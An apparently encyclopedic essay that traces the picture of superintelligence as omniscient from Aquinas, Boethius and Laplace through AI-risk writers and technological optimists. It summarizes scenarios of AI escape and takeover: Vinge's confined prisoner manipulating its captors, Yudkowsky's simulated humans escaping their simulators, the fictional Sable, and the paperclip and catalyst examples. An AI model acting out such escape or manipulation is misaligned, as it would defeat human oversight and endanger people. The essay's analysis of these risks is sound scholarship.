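# Superintelligence pictured as an all-knowing god: where the picture comes from and which arguments depend on it

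## What it means to know everything

AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that would greatly outperform the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. People who fear such a system and people who look forward to it often say it would know everything, foresee everything and understand itself completely, descriptions that theologians once reserved for God. Over many centuries, philosophers worked out what a mind that knows everything would have to be like and how it could know what it knows. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied much of this account to physics. Both the older account and Laplace's version can be used to measure how much knowledge a given description of superintelligence involves.

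### Superintelligence and omniscience

Edward Wierenga's *Omniscience* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) defines a being S as omniscient if, for every proposition p, if p is true then S knows p. This definition implies that S also knows which propositions are false, because for every false proposition there is a true one stating that it is false. It also implies that S believes nothing false, as long as nobody can believe the denial of something she fully knows to be true. The usual gloss, "knows every truth and believes nothing false", therefore requires no more than Wierenga's definition does.

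Omniscience is different from infallibility, which is the inability to hold a false belief. A being might know every truth and yet have been capable of error, in which case it would be omniscient but not infallible. An oracle that spoke only when it was certain, and could not be wrong when it spoke, might be infallible and still know very little.

Superintelligence is defined by how a system's performance compares with that of human beings, so a system could outperform them by any margin and still be ignorant of almost everything. A commenter on an essay by the researchers Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson imagines an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed, all working together and equipped with trillions of robot bodies. Such a system would hopelessly outclass humanity but, as the commenter remarks, it would still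 not be omniscient.

Even unlimited intelligence would not make a system omniscient. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a superintelligence with any amount of computing power, memory and bandwidth, limited only by the laws of physics. This system still could not forecast the weather far ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially, and every measurement has some error. More thinking does not supply the missing measurements. How much this would hold a superintelligence back is a separate question, since one can prepare for bad weather without predicting it.

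### God's knowledge in Aquinas and Boethius

Believers ascribed omniscience to God for several reasons. The Bible describes his knowledge as vast. The doctrine of providence, which holds that God directs every event towards a good end, seems to require that he know about them all. And the eleventh-century theologian Anselm held that God is whatever it is better to be than not to be, which would include having knowledge. Complete knowledge became one of the classical divine attributes, alongside unlimited power, perfect goodness, timelessness and complete self-knowledge.

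Thomas Aquinas gave the doctrine its best-known form in the thirteenth century, in question 14 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, available in English as the Thomistic Institute's *Of God's Knowledge*. Aquinas begins with God's knowledge of himself, and most of the rest depends on it. For Aquinas, to comprehend a thing is to know it as perfectly as it can be known. A person comprehends a theorem by being able to prove it, not by having probable grounds for believing it. Aquinas thinks a thing is knowable to the extent that it is actual, and that God is wholly actual, with nothing in him unrealised. He also holds that God's power to know is as great as God's being. He concludes that God comprehends himself and that nothing in God is hidden from him.

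Aquinas considers an objection that also arises for machines that model themselves. If God understands himself, then he understands that he understands himself, and so on without end. Aquinas replies that the regress arises only if the knower is distinct from the act of knowing. In God, he says, the intellect, the thing it understands and the act of understanding are the same, so God needs no further act to understand that he understands. This reply, if it works at all, works only for a being without parts.

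Aquinas argues that God knows all other things by knowing himself perfectly. He reasons that nobody knows a power perfectly without knowing what it extends to, and God's power extends to everything because he is the first cause of everything. God therefore sees all other things in himself, much as one sees a man in a mirror. Some earlier thinkers had concluded that God must then know things only in a general way, just as fire, if it knew the nature of heat, would know hot things only as hot. Aquinas rejects this because general knowledge is imperfect, so God must know each thing as distinct from every other.

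God's knowledge, when joined to his will, causes the things he knows rather than coming from them. A builder similarly knows a house before it stands, and it stands because of what he knew and chose to do, whereas a visitor learns about the house by looking at it. God also knows whatever he or any creature could make, think or say, including what never comes about.

According to Aquinas, God does not reason. Human thought moves from one topic to the next and from premises to a conclusion, but God sees everything together. Someone who works towards a conclusion does not know it when she starts, so for Aquinas even a flawless reasoner would count as an imperfect knower. Not every theist agrees. The philosopher George Mavrodes, whom Wierenga cites, has conjectured that God knows everything by inference.

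Aquinas follows Boethius on time. Boethius, a Roman philosopher, wrote the *Consolation of Philosophy* around 524 as a condemned prisoner. In its last book, available in English on Project Gutenberg, he worries that if God knows today what someone will do tomorrow, it seems she cannot do anything else. He answers that God sees all of time as present and so, strictly speaking, does not know things in advance. Eternity, he writes, is "the possession of endless life whole and perfect at a single moment." Lasting forever is not enough, because a world without beginning or end would still exist one moment at a time, with yesterday already lost and tomorrow not yet reached. God sees tomorrow's action as a bystander sees a man walking down the street. Watching the man does not force him to walk. If one sees him walking, it is necessary that he is walking, but this necessity is conditional and leaves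 him free, unlike the necessity with which the sun rises.

Aquinas illustrates the same idea with a road. A traveller on it does not see the people behind him, while someone looking down from a height sees everyone on the road at once.

Most current interpreters think Boethius places God outside time altogether, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anicius Manlius Severinus Boethius* offers a different reading, in which his argument depends on the knower's way of knowing. It is also doubtful that placing God outside time solves the problem. Alvin Plantinga and Linda Zagzebski, among others, reply that the puzzle can be restated without foreknowledge. For example, it was already true eighty years ago that God eternally knows that Jones mows his lawn tomorrow. If no one can control the past, that truth seems to constrain Jones as much as a prediction would.

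Jainism, an ancient religion of India, has no creator god but allows that a human being can become omniscient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jaina Philosophy* (2023), Jains hold that each living thing has a self whose nature is unobstructed consciousness. Karma, which they conceive as a very fine kind of matter, sticks to the self through the passions and obstructs this consciousness. Ascetic practice clears the matter away, leaving complete knowledge. But the liberated knower has no intentions and is cut off from everything else, so such a mind could influence nothing and would never carry out a task, let alone outperform anyone at it.

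### Laplace's intellect

Laplace described an all-knowing mind to explain probability. Near the start of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), he asks the reader to imagine an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything nature contains. If it could also analyse these data, it could express in one formula the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom. Nothing would be uncertain for it, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes." Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon.

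Laplace's phrase about the future being present could almost have come from Boethius. So could the scope of the imagined intellect's knowledge, which covers everything that ever happens. But Laplace's intellect gets its knowledge by calculating from data. It does not cause the things it knows, and Laplace nowhere has it learn about the world by contemplating itself. In Aquinas's terms, its knowledge is discursive, because it has to reason from the present state to the future one.

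Aquinas had considered and rejected a proposal of this kind. He reports that some thinkers compared God to an astrologer who can foretell every eclipse because he knows all the general movements of the heavens. Aquinas objected that knowing general causes never gives knowledge of an individual. Someone who knows Socrates as a pale man, the son of Sophroniscus, does not yet know him as this particular man. Aquinas also held that whoever knows a contingent event (one that could go either way) only through its causes can only conjecture about it. Laplace's intellect avoids the objection about individuals, at least in part, because its data include the position of every body. As for contingent events, Laplace denied that there are any. He held that every event, however small, follows from the laws of nature as necessarily as the revolutions of the sun, that even the freest will needs a motive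 to set it going, and that chance is a word for human ignorance.

Laplace thought astronomy gave grounds for this idea. In 1456 a comet had spread terror across Europe. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and announced that it would return around the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it, and put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. The comet came back that year. Laplace thought its orbit and the path of a molecule of air differed only in how much people know about them.

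Laplace did not expect anyone to become the intellect he described. He wrote that the search for truth continually leads the human mind towards it, but that the mind "will always remain infinitely removed." The passage isn't about machines, but it offers no support for the idea that steady progress ends in total knowledge. Halley and Clairaut used observations spanning more than two centuries to predict the return of one comet.

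### Grades of knowledge

There is a wide range between knowing a little more than one's neighbour and knowing everything. Dividing it into five grades is enough to sort most claims about superintelligence.

1. *Relative advantage: knowing more than any rival.* Laplace supplies an example. There are three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white, and someone is about to draw from urn C. A player who knows nothing else puts the chance of black at one third. A player who has learned that urn A holds white balls puts it at one half. If the ignorant player offers odds of two to one against black, which look fair to her, the informed player can expect to gain half of whatever he stakes. He does not know what colour the ball is. He only knows more than she does.

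2. *Everything that a physical reasoner could learn.* This is the unlimited but law-abiding superintelligence of Heninger and Johnson, and the weather is their example. They put the point at which detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages at about ten days. Better instruments would push that point back, though slowly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Instruments a thousand times more precise then buy about ten doublings, or twenty extra days, and the next twenty days require another thousandfold improvement.

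3. *The whole physical state of the world, and with it the whole future.* This is what Laplace's intellect has. It could trace one molecule of air through next year's storms. It needs exact data for this, because in a chaotic system approximate data do not yield even an approximate future for very long.

4. *Every logical consequence of what one knows.* The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win. Someone with this grade of knowledge who had just learned the rules would already know the answer. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

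5. *Every truth.* This is omniscience in the full sense. It covers Aquinas's example of things that creatures could have made or thought and never did, which no survey of the actual positions of atoms would list. Some philosophers have offered proofs that nothing could know every truth.

Logical omniscience is an idea from mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* sets out the standard model, which represents what a person knows by listing the situations she cannot tell apart from the real one. She knows a statement if it is true in every situation on the list. Suppose Zoe cannot tell whether the hen and the dog are both in the yard or only the hen is. She knows that the hen is in the yard, because it is there in both situations, but she does not know whether the dog is, because it is there in only one.

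Now let ψ be any statement that follows logically from φ. Every situation in which φ is true is one in which ψ is true. If φ is true in all the situations on Zoe's list, ψ must be as well, and so by the definition she knows it, however long and difficult the proof. In symbols, writing K for "Zoe knows that", the model guarantees

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).

The model also implies that an agent knows every truth of pure logic, since those truths hold in all situations. This follows from how the model represents knowledge and was not included as a discovery about minds. Computer scientists and game theorists often tolerate it because it is harmless for many purposes.

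Zoe's case also shows that the five grades don't strictly build on one another, since she has perfect logic but cannot say where the dog is. A logically omniscient mind might know almost nothing about the world, or its complete physical state, or anything in between, so judging a claim that relies on logical omniscience requires asking what else the mind is supposed to know.

### Complete self-knowledge

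Complete self-knowledge means knowing every truth about oneself, including everything one will ever conclude and do. Omniscience includes it, but people may also claim it for a mind they otherwise place quite low on the scale, so it is best to treat it as a separate requirement. In Aquinas's God the two go together because God knows other things by knowing himself as their cause. A mind that did not cause the world could not know the world in this way, so it might understand itself completely and still know nothing about what is happening around it.

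A system can have a complete description of itself without knowing everything about itself. The programmer who wrote a chess program has every line of its code but often cannot say what move it will play next. A program given a perfect copy of its own code would be in much the same position. The code may determine what the program will conclude, but working out that conclusion can take as long as running the program. The problem is harder still for machines that improve themselves.

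Another gap lies between knowing facts about a person and knowing that one is that person. The philosopher Norman Kretzmann, whose argument Wierenga discusses, imagined a man named Jones in hospital with amnesia. If Jones has also lost track of where he is, he might read in a newspaper that Jones is in the hospital and believe it without realising that he himself is the patient. Even if someone gave him a file containing every fact about Jones, he would still have to find out that the file was about him.

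### Literal claims, figures of speech and assumptions

Someone who says of a future machine, "It will know everything you are going to do," could be doing at least three things, and they call for different replies.

A writer who calls a superintelligence all-knowing may mean it literally, as Aquinas meant what he wrote about God. The claim is then false if the machine fails to foresee even one action, and the writer needs to explain how the machine could know so much. Great intelligence is not a sufficient explanation, because even a very intelligent forecaster could not predict the weather far ahead without extremely precise measurements of current conditions.

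Someone who says a superintelligence will know everything may be using a figure of speech. People say that a goalkeeper knew exactly where the ball was going when they mean that the goalkeeper read the striker better than most would have. Objecting to this way of talking would be pedantic, but it is useful to restate the claim in plain words ("it will usually guess right, and much more often than you would") and see whether the rest of the argument still holds.

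A writer who describes an all-knowing agent may instead be making a simplifying assumption. A game theorist can assume that players see every consequence of what they know, to find out what would happen if they did, without believing that such players exist. Laplace's intellect is roughly this kind of assumption too, since he uses it to explain what people lack when they have to rely on probabilities. The way to test such an assumption is to relax it and see what happens to the result. Only some results about perfect reasoners still hold when the reasoners make occasional mistakes.

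A writer who moves from one of these uses to another without noticing can draw conclusions that the first use doesn't support. For example, a writer might compare superintelligence to an all-knowing chess opponent, meaning only that it would win, and a few pages later conclude that no human plan could ever surprise it. Winning at chess requires being better than the opponent, though not necessarily by much. To be impossible to surprise, a superintelligence would have to know every plan that anyone is going to form, and the chess comparison gives no reason to think it would.

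## How arguments about AI risk describe what a superintelligence would know

Writers who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity rarely claim that it would know everything. Their main argument is that machines may become better than people at science, planning, persuasion and designing other machines. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a machine the goals its makers intend. If it had other goals, people would have to stop an opponent that was better than they were at every skill needed to stop it. This argument requires the machine to be more capable than people, but not all-knowing. The same writers have also described machines that learn an astonishing amount from almost nothing, however, and a few have used the word "god". How much those passages matter depends on whether the argument needs them.

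### Good and Vinge

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known early form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument relies on only one part of the definition, skill at designing machines, and requires the machine to know more than human engineers only about that subject.

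Good thought this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Some quotations of Good omit the condition, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. This condition involves the most demanding knowledge Good ascribes to the machine, which would have to understand its own workings well enough to advise others on containing it, though that is still far less than complete self-knowledge.

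Good did mention a god, in a pun at the end of the paper's abstract, with the guess that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." In Greek drama, a deus ex machina was a god lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve the plot. Elsewhere Good expected rather little of the machines' wisdom, and far less than omniscience. A Roanoke College page quotes Good as saying that they "could even make useful political and economic suggestions".

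Some readers have found omniscience in Good's definition. Patheos' *The Divine Attributes of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the definition, concludes that it describes a god or a demon, and asks how anyone could control an omniscient being. It adds in brackets that the being might only be omniscient relative to us. This is no longer a claim of omniscience, since a being could know far more than people do without knowing everything.

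Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) distinguishes weakly superhuman minds, which are like ours but run very fast, from strongly superhuman minds, which are better in kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. He suggested imagining a dog's mind running at high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of its thoughts would add up to one human insight.

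Vinge's argument that nobody could keep such a machine locked up uses only the weak kind. He compares the machine to a person shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that half a minute for them is about a year for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The prisoner has ordinary human cunning and an enormous amount of time, but doesn't know what the captors will do next and has to work out what they might fall for.

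Vinge mentions gods when he imagines things going well. If people could build safety rules into the machines, they would have willing servants with a thousand times their abilities, in a universe "filled with benevolent gods". He adds that one of his wishes might be to become one of them. A thousand times human ability is still finite, so "gods" is a figure of speech here. He later goes further and pictures the new era, at its best, as a place where minds truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries. This sounds like a theologian describing heaven, but it is a hope, and he doesn't use it in his arguments that the Singularity is coming and that confinement will fail.

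### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, describes its subject as a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. Bostrom took his starting point from Good and quotes Good's definition, including its condition, in a passage reproduced by the e-book service Bookmate.

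One of Bostrom's best-known examples depends on the machine not being omniscient. Suppose an AI has the goal of making a million paperclips, and has made them. Bostrom points out that it might still not stop, because a sensible reasoner is never completely certain that it has reached its goal. It may have miscounted, or its sensors may be faulty. If nothing else matters to it, even a one-in-a-billion chance of error is a reason to build better instruments and count again, and it could keep turning more of the planet into counting equipment. An omniscient machine would know that it had made a million paperclips and would have no reason to do anything more. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that cannot tell whether it is living in a computer simulation, which an omniscient one would know.

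Bostrom also discusses leaving ethical questions to a machine, which would need much more knowledge because it would have to work out what humanity would want on reflection. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not depend on that proposal.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, at least where there is room to improve on what humans do. This is a modest definition for such an alarming book. The condition about room to improve matters because some tasks leave none. Two careful children, for example, already play noughts and crosses as well as any mind could. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper from the institute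 by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, also uses comparative terms. It restates Good's argument as one about machines that keep spotting further improvements and leave human intelligence "far behind".

The book also says that the machine would understand what its makers wanted, and its argument does rely on this. People often object that an intelligent system would realise that nobody meant it to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would realise this, but deny that it would care. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten explains the point with an example that Yudkowsky also uses. People know that evolution shaped them to leave as many surviving children as possible, but hardly anyone arranges their life around doing so. The premise about the machine's understanding is undemanding, since the machine needs to understand its makers only about as well as they understand one another.

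The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes and defeats humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one way events could go, to illustrate their argument, which doesn't depend on it. If Sable's plan would fail, they would say that a cleverer machine would choose a different one.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), part short story and part essay, comes closest to crediting a machine with godlike knowledge. It imagines a world where people are much cleverer than in ours, with one potential Einstein in every thousand. One night stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second as seen from Earth. The flickers encode a picture in 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which takes a month and a half to arrive. A second picture begins ten years later, and a third ten years after that. The senders are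 beings outside the people's universe, which is a simulation on the senders' computer. People study each picture for a decade, work out the physics of the outside world, and eventually escape into it. The people represent an AI, and the slow-witted aliens represent us.

Yudkowsky then concludes that even Einstein wasted nearly all the evidence available to him. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, have invented general relativity as a hypothesis it was directly considering, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis." It might guess the theory from a single frame if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

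#### The reasoner Yudkowsky has in mind

The claim makes sense only relative to an ideal he mentions, Solomonoff induction, which is named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The method starts with every computer program that could generate a stream of observations. It gives a program L bits long a starting weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. After each new observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else. It then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. If two programs remain and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one counts 2^10, or 1,024, times as much.

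No computer can carry this out, since it would have to know what infinitely many programs will do, including some that run forever without producing any more output. The ideal reasoner sees at once what every hypothesis implies, which is very close to logical omniscience. But it starts out knowing nothing about the world and has to learn every fact from observation.

Yudkowsky accepts that this sets limits, and lists three. One more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version. A bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity provides no information about it. He objects that people hear "there is a limit" and imagine one near human performance. He compares this to a supernova, whose power output is limited but far beyond what a flame-retardant suit could protect against.

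Even a modest edge in this sort of inference makes a big difference. A commenter beneath the story compares someone who can rule out half of the remaining hypotheses each day with someone who can rule out only a quarter. The first needs 20 days to get from a million hypotheses down to one, and the second needs 49 (after a slight correction to the commenter's arithmetic). The first person gets the answer 29 days sooner without knowing everything.

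#### What three frames contain

The physicist who blogs as titotal criticizes the apple sentence in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023), but grants that a mind with no prior knowledge could learn an enormous amount from the first frames. From two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, it could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space, because patches near the middle of the red region shift further than those near the edge and some disappear round the side. From three frames, it could tell that the apple's speed changes.

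Three equally spaced frames of a falling apple give only one measure of how much its speed changed, h₃ − 2h₂ + h₁, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are its heights in the three frames. Any three heights are compatible with constant acceleration, so at least four frames are needed to test whether the acceleration is constant. titotal points out that after a few more, further frames add almost nothing.

The cause of the fall is harder to work out. Newton's law holds that all masses attract one another, with a force that weakens as the square of the distance, but on screen everything just goes down. Two falling apples don't visibly approach each other, which if anything counts against the law. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is under three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds it would move each of them little more than a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten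 times smaller because of a slip that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

To arrive at Newton's law of gravity from the video, the machine would have to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple was somewhere out of shot. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pushes or pulls on things with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. More footage of this kind would never settle which explanation is right, because nobody inside a small closed cabin can tell acceleration from gravity. Einstein built general relativity on that fact, which might encourage someone defending the apple example.

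The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from telescopes. Mercury's orbit drifts by about 40 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows, and starlight grazing the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. The video shows neither effect. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its apple and grass pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity. A machine that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

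#### Replies to titotal

One reply is that titotal has read too much into the sentence, since Yudkowsky wrote "hypothesis" and not "conclusion". On the ideal he invokes, though, this rescues the claim by making it trivial. A Solomonoff reasoner gives some weight to every computable theory before the camera is even switched on. If the third frame is to matter, it must raise general relativity's standing, and Bayes' rule shows what that would take. Writing GR for general relativity and N for Newton's theory,

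P(GR | frames) / P(N | frames) = [P(frames | GR) / P(frames | N)] × [P(GR) / P(N)].

At a webcam's precision, both theories predict the same three frames of the falling apple, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the frames don't change the odds between the theories.

General relativity could then be a serious candidate only if it was simple enough to start with, and the best of titotal's critics in the LessWrong discussion of the essay argued that it was. The critic said the equations are short in the right mathematics, which a superintelligence would have, even though they look forbidding to people who learned Newton first. The critic also distinguished a theory that is short to state from one that is quick to compute, since only the first kind of simplicity counts here. titotal conceded that general relativity may well be the simplest theory that fits everything Einstein knew about light and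 electromagnetism. But a machine with three pictures has none of that information, and a one-line rule that things accelerate downwards fits the pictures just as well.

A hypothesis that explains a video has to specify more than the laws of physics. It also needs what participants in the discussion called bridge rules, which pick out a planet, an apple and a camera and turn all this into pixels. One participant thought that the bridge rules might fit in a megabyte and the laws in under a kilobyte, so a few images could in principle hold enough information. Another replied that the ideal reasoner would probably prefer uglier laws that produced the images more directly. At the extreme, a program could simply list the pixels. Against titotal, one participant recalled that Leibniz criticized Newton's absolute space without any new data, and that Einstein was confident of general relativity before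 astronomers confirmed it. But both men had much more evidence about the world than a few images of an apple would provide.

The critic who defended the theory's simplicity declined to defend the three-frame claim, and added that Yudkowsky sometimes says things "much stronger than necessary for his larger point". It seems that titotal is right about the apple and that Yudkowsky's case for danger doesn't depend on that claim.

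The story itself supports titotal's view of evidence. After ten years with the first picture, a planet full of Einsteins is left with two rival theories. The second picture refutes one of them, and the third forces a major revision of the other. When the humans finally act, they get onto the aliens' internet, read reports of the aliens' experiments to get the observations they lack, and pay someone to mix chemicals that arrive by post. This takes three alien days, which for the humans is half a billion years. So the humans win through speed, secrecy and data that others had collected. titotal says the same of real machines, which would have far more information than two or three frames provide.

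Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Such a system would have Maxwell's equations, special relativity and the unexplained anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which is nearly everything that titotal says is missing from the video. Passing the test would show that the AI can reason extraordinarily well from good evidence, but not that it could reach the same theory without that evidence.

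### Not knowing how it would win

Near the end of *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that he would like to say no mind, not even a superintelligence, will ever come close to using its evidence efficiently. He then takes this back because he does not trust his ability to set limits on such minds. He would still bet on it, but not at very extreme odds. He is describing the limits of his own knowledge, not claiming that such minds have no limits. Earlier in the story, he lists three limits that he thinks nothing can exceed.

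When asked exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, writers on AI risk usually answer that nobody can say, and they often compare the question to one about chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure that he will lose, even though he cannot name the move that will beat him. If he could, he would be a grandmaster too. His inability to predict her play does not imply that she has any special knowledge of what he will do.

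Compare two claims:

- No human can predict what the machine will do.
- The machine can predict what every human will do.

Something can be unpredictable to us without knowing a lot. Nobody can predict where a roulette ball will land, for example, because its motion is chaotic. Something can also be unpredictable because it is cleverer than we are, or because we haven't looked at it carefully.

Much of what sounds like omniscience in this literature is a claim about the limits of human understanding. Good asked "who am I to guess" what principles later machines would devise. Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. He ended by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, for whom God is what mind becomes once it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension. A mind could meet that definition without knowing everything, just as a person is beyond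 a dog's comprehension without being omniscient.

A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing how, because grandmasters have beaten beginners thousands of times. There is no such record for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Anyone who says "I can't tell you how, but it would win" therefore needs some other reason to believe it would win, since not knowing how is not evidence that it would.

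Some people who worry about AI risk have said what they don't expect a superintelligence to know. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* agrees that nobody could forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, and calls such a forecast "a crazy thing to expect anyway".

### "God-like AI"

Ian Hogarth popularized the expression "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023. He was an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, and two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce. Al-Sibai, in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, reports that Hogarth chose the expression because he felt that the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, did not convey the enormity of the technology. He defined God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns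 and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision, and can transform the world around it.

Most of these descriptions would also fit a capable human, and none of them describes omniscience. Even a fox understands its environment without supervision. When Hogarth writes that God-like AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding", he is again describing what people would fail to understand.

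Hogarth uses "God-like AI" for two very different things. He introduces it as another name for AGI, which he says usually means a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can. Marcellus' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* quotes this passage. In the closing paragraphs of the *FT* essay, Hogarth warns of "a God-like AI capable of infinite self-improvement". A reader who sees one name used for both may accept the second after seeing evidence only for the first.

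One of Hogarth's examples doesn't require an all-knowing machine. It comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) retells it. The United Nations asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic, specifying that by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The AI invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly dies. The machine has to be very good at chemistry, but the result is the same whether it foresees the suffocation and disregards it or never considers it. If anything, a machine that doesn't know what its catalyst will do is more dangerous.

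Since then critics have used the word about other people. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) attributes the vision of a "godlike" AI to a faction it calls the Doomsayers. In December 2025 James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, wrote in the magazine *Noema* that the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, seemed set on being the champion who creates "God-like intelligence so that it might be restrained", a line quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*

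The best-known warnings of 2025 don't call superintelligence "God-like". Yudkowsky and Soares define it by comparison with humans, and so does the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised that October to call for a ban on building it. The letter's signatories worry about systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This plainer wording has a practical advantage for them. Anyone who hears "God-like" can rightly reply that no machine will ever be a god, and so avoid the question of whether machines could outperform people.

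## How technological optimists and AI builders describe it

People who welcome advanced AI use religious language more freely than people who fear it, and a few of them mean it literally. The clearest case is the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that life will eventually know everything that can be known, and called the result God. The company heads and investors who talk this way today usually claim much less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the religious language and has listed factors that would limit even a very intelligent machine.

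### Teilhard's Omega Point

The French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote his best-known book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, in the 1930s, but it came out only in 1955, after his death. Teilhard thought evolution has a direction. Matter forms ever more complex arrangements, and consciousness comes with complexity. Life spread over the Earth first, and then thought did, forming a layer he called the noosphere. Since the Earth is a closed sphere, people cannot keep spreading out, so they press in on one another, communicate more, and increasingly think together. Teilhard expected this to end in a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

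Teilhard's Omega is all-knowing only because he identified it with the Christian God. He did not argue that evolution would produce omniscience. He gave Omega four attributes (autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence), and knowledge is not among them. "Actuality" means that Omega already exists and draws the world towards itself, so nobody has to build it. Teilhard welcomed computers in a 1947 essay, but mainly because they relieve human brains of tedious work.

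### Tipler's final computation

Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, borrowed Teilhard's term and tried to turn the idea into physics. He and the cosmologist John Barrow presented a version in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), and Tipler developed it in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing is a kind of computer, and a person is a program. Any machine that runs the program has the person.
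2. Life never dies out, and so it has an infinite amount of computing ahead of it. Tipler assumed this.
3. The universe will stop expanding and collapse in a "Big Crunch" a finite number of years from now. Infinite computing can still fit into the time left if it keeps speeding up.
4. The collapse provides the energy. Computing gets more expensive as the universe heats up, but if space shrinks at different rates in different directions, the energy that life can extract grows faster than the cost.
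5. Life in every region stays in contact with life in every other. This requires light to cross the shrinking universe infinitely many times, which an ordinary collapse would not allow. Tipler thought life could steer the collapse, squeezing space along one direction at a time. Since the collapse is chaotic, small pushes at the right moments would be enough.
6. Memory grows without limit. At the end, life has stored "all bits of knowledge which it is logically possible to know".

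The third step sounds impossible but is sound mathematics. Suppose that a year remains and that each thought takes half the time that is left. The first thought takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and there is always time for another. Similarly, if a computer performs c/t operations per second when t seconds remain, the number it completes between T seconds and ε seconds before the end is

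∫ (c/t) dt from ε to T = c ln(T/ε),

which grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero.

Barrow and Tipler added in a note that a theologian might want to call life at the Omega Point omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. So Tipler asserts literal omniscience, or something very close to it. "Everything that can be known" includes every truth only if every truth can be known, which some philosophers deny.

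It is also hard to say who would have this knowledge, or when. The Omega Point is the edge of time rather than a moment in it, much as 1 is the limit of the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, which gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it. At any actual moment, however late, life has completed a finite number of computations and stored a finite amount of information, so no one in Tipler's universe ever becomes omniscient. A believer might reply that God was never supposed to be in time either, as Boethius held, but Boethius's God has all of time present to him, while Tipler's living things only ever approach the end of it.

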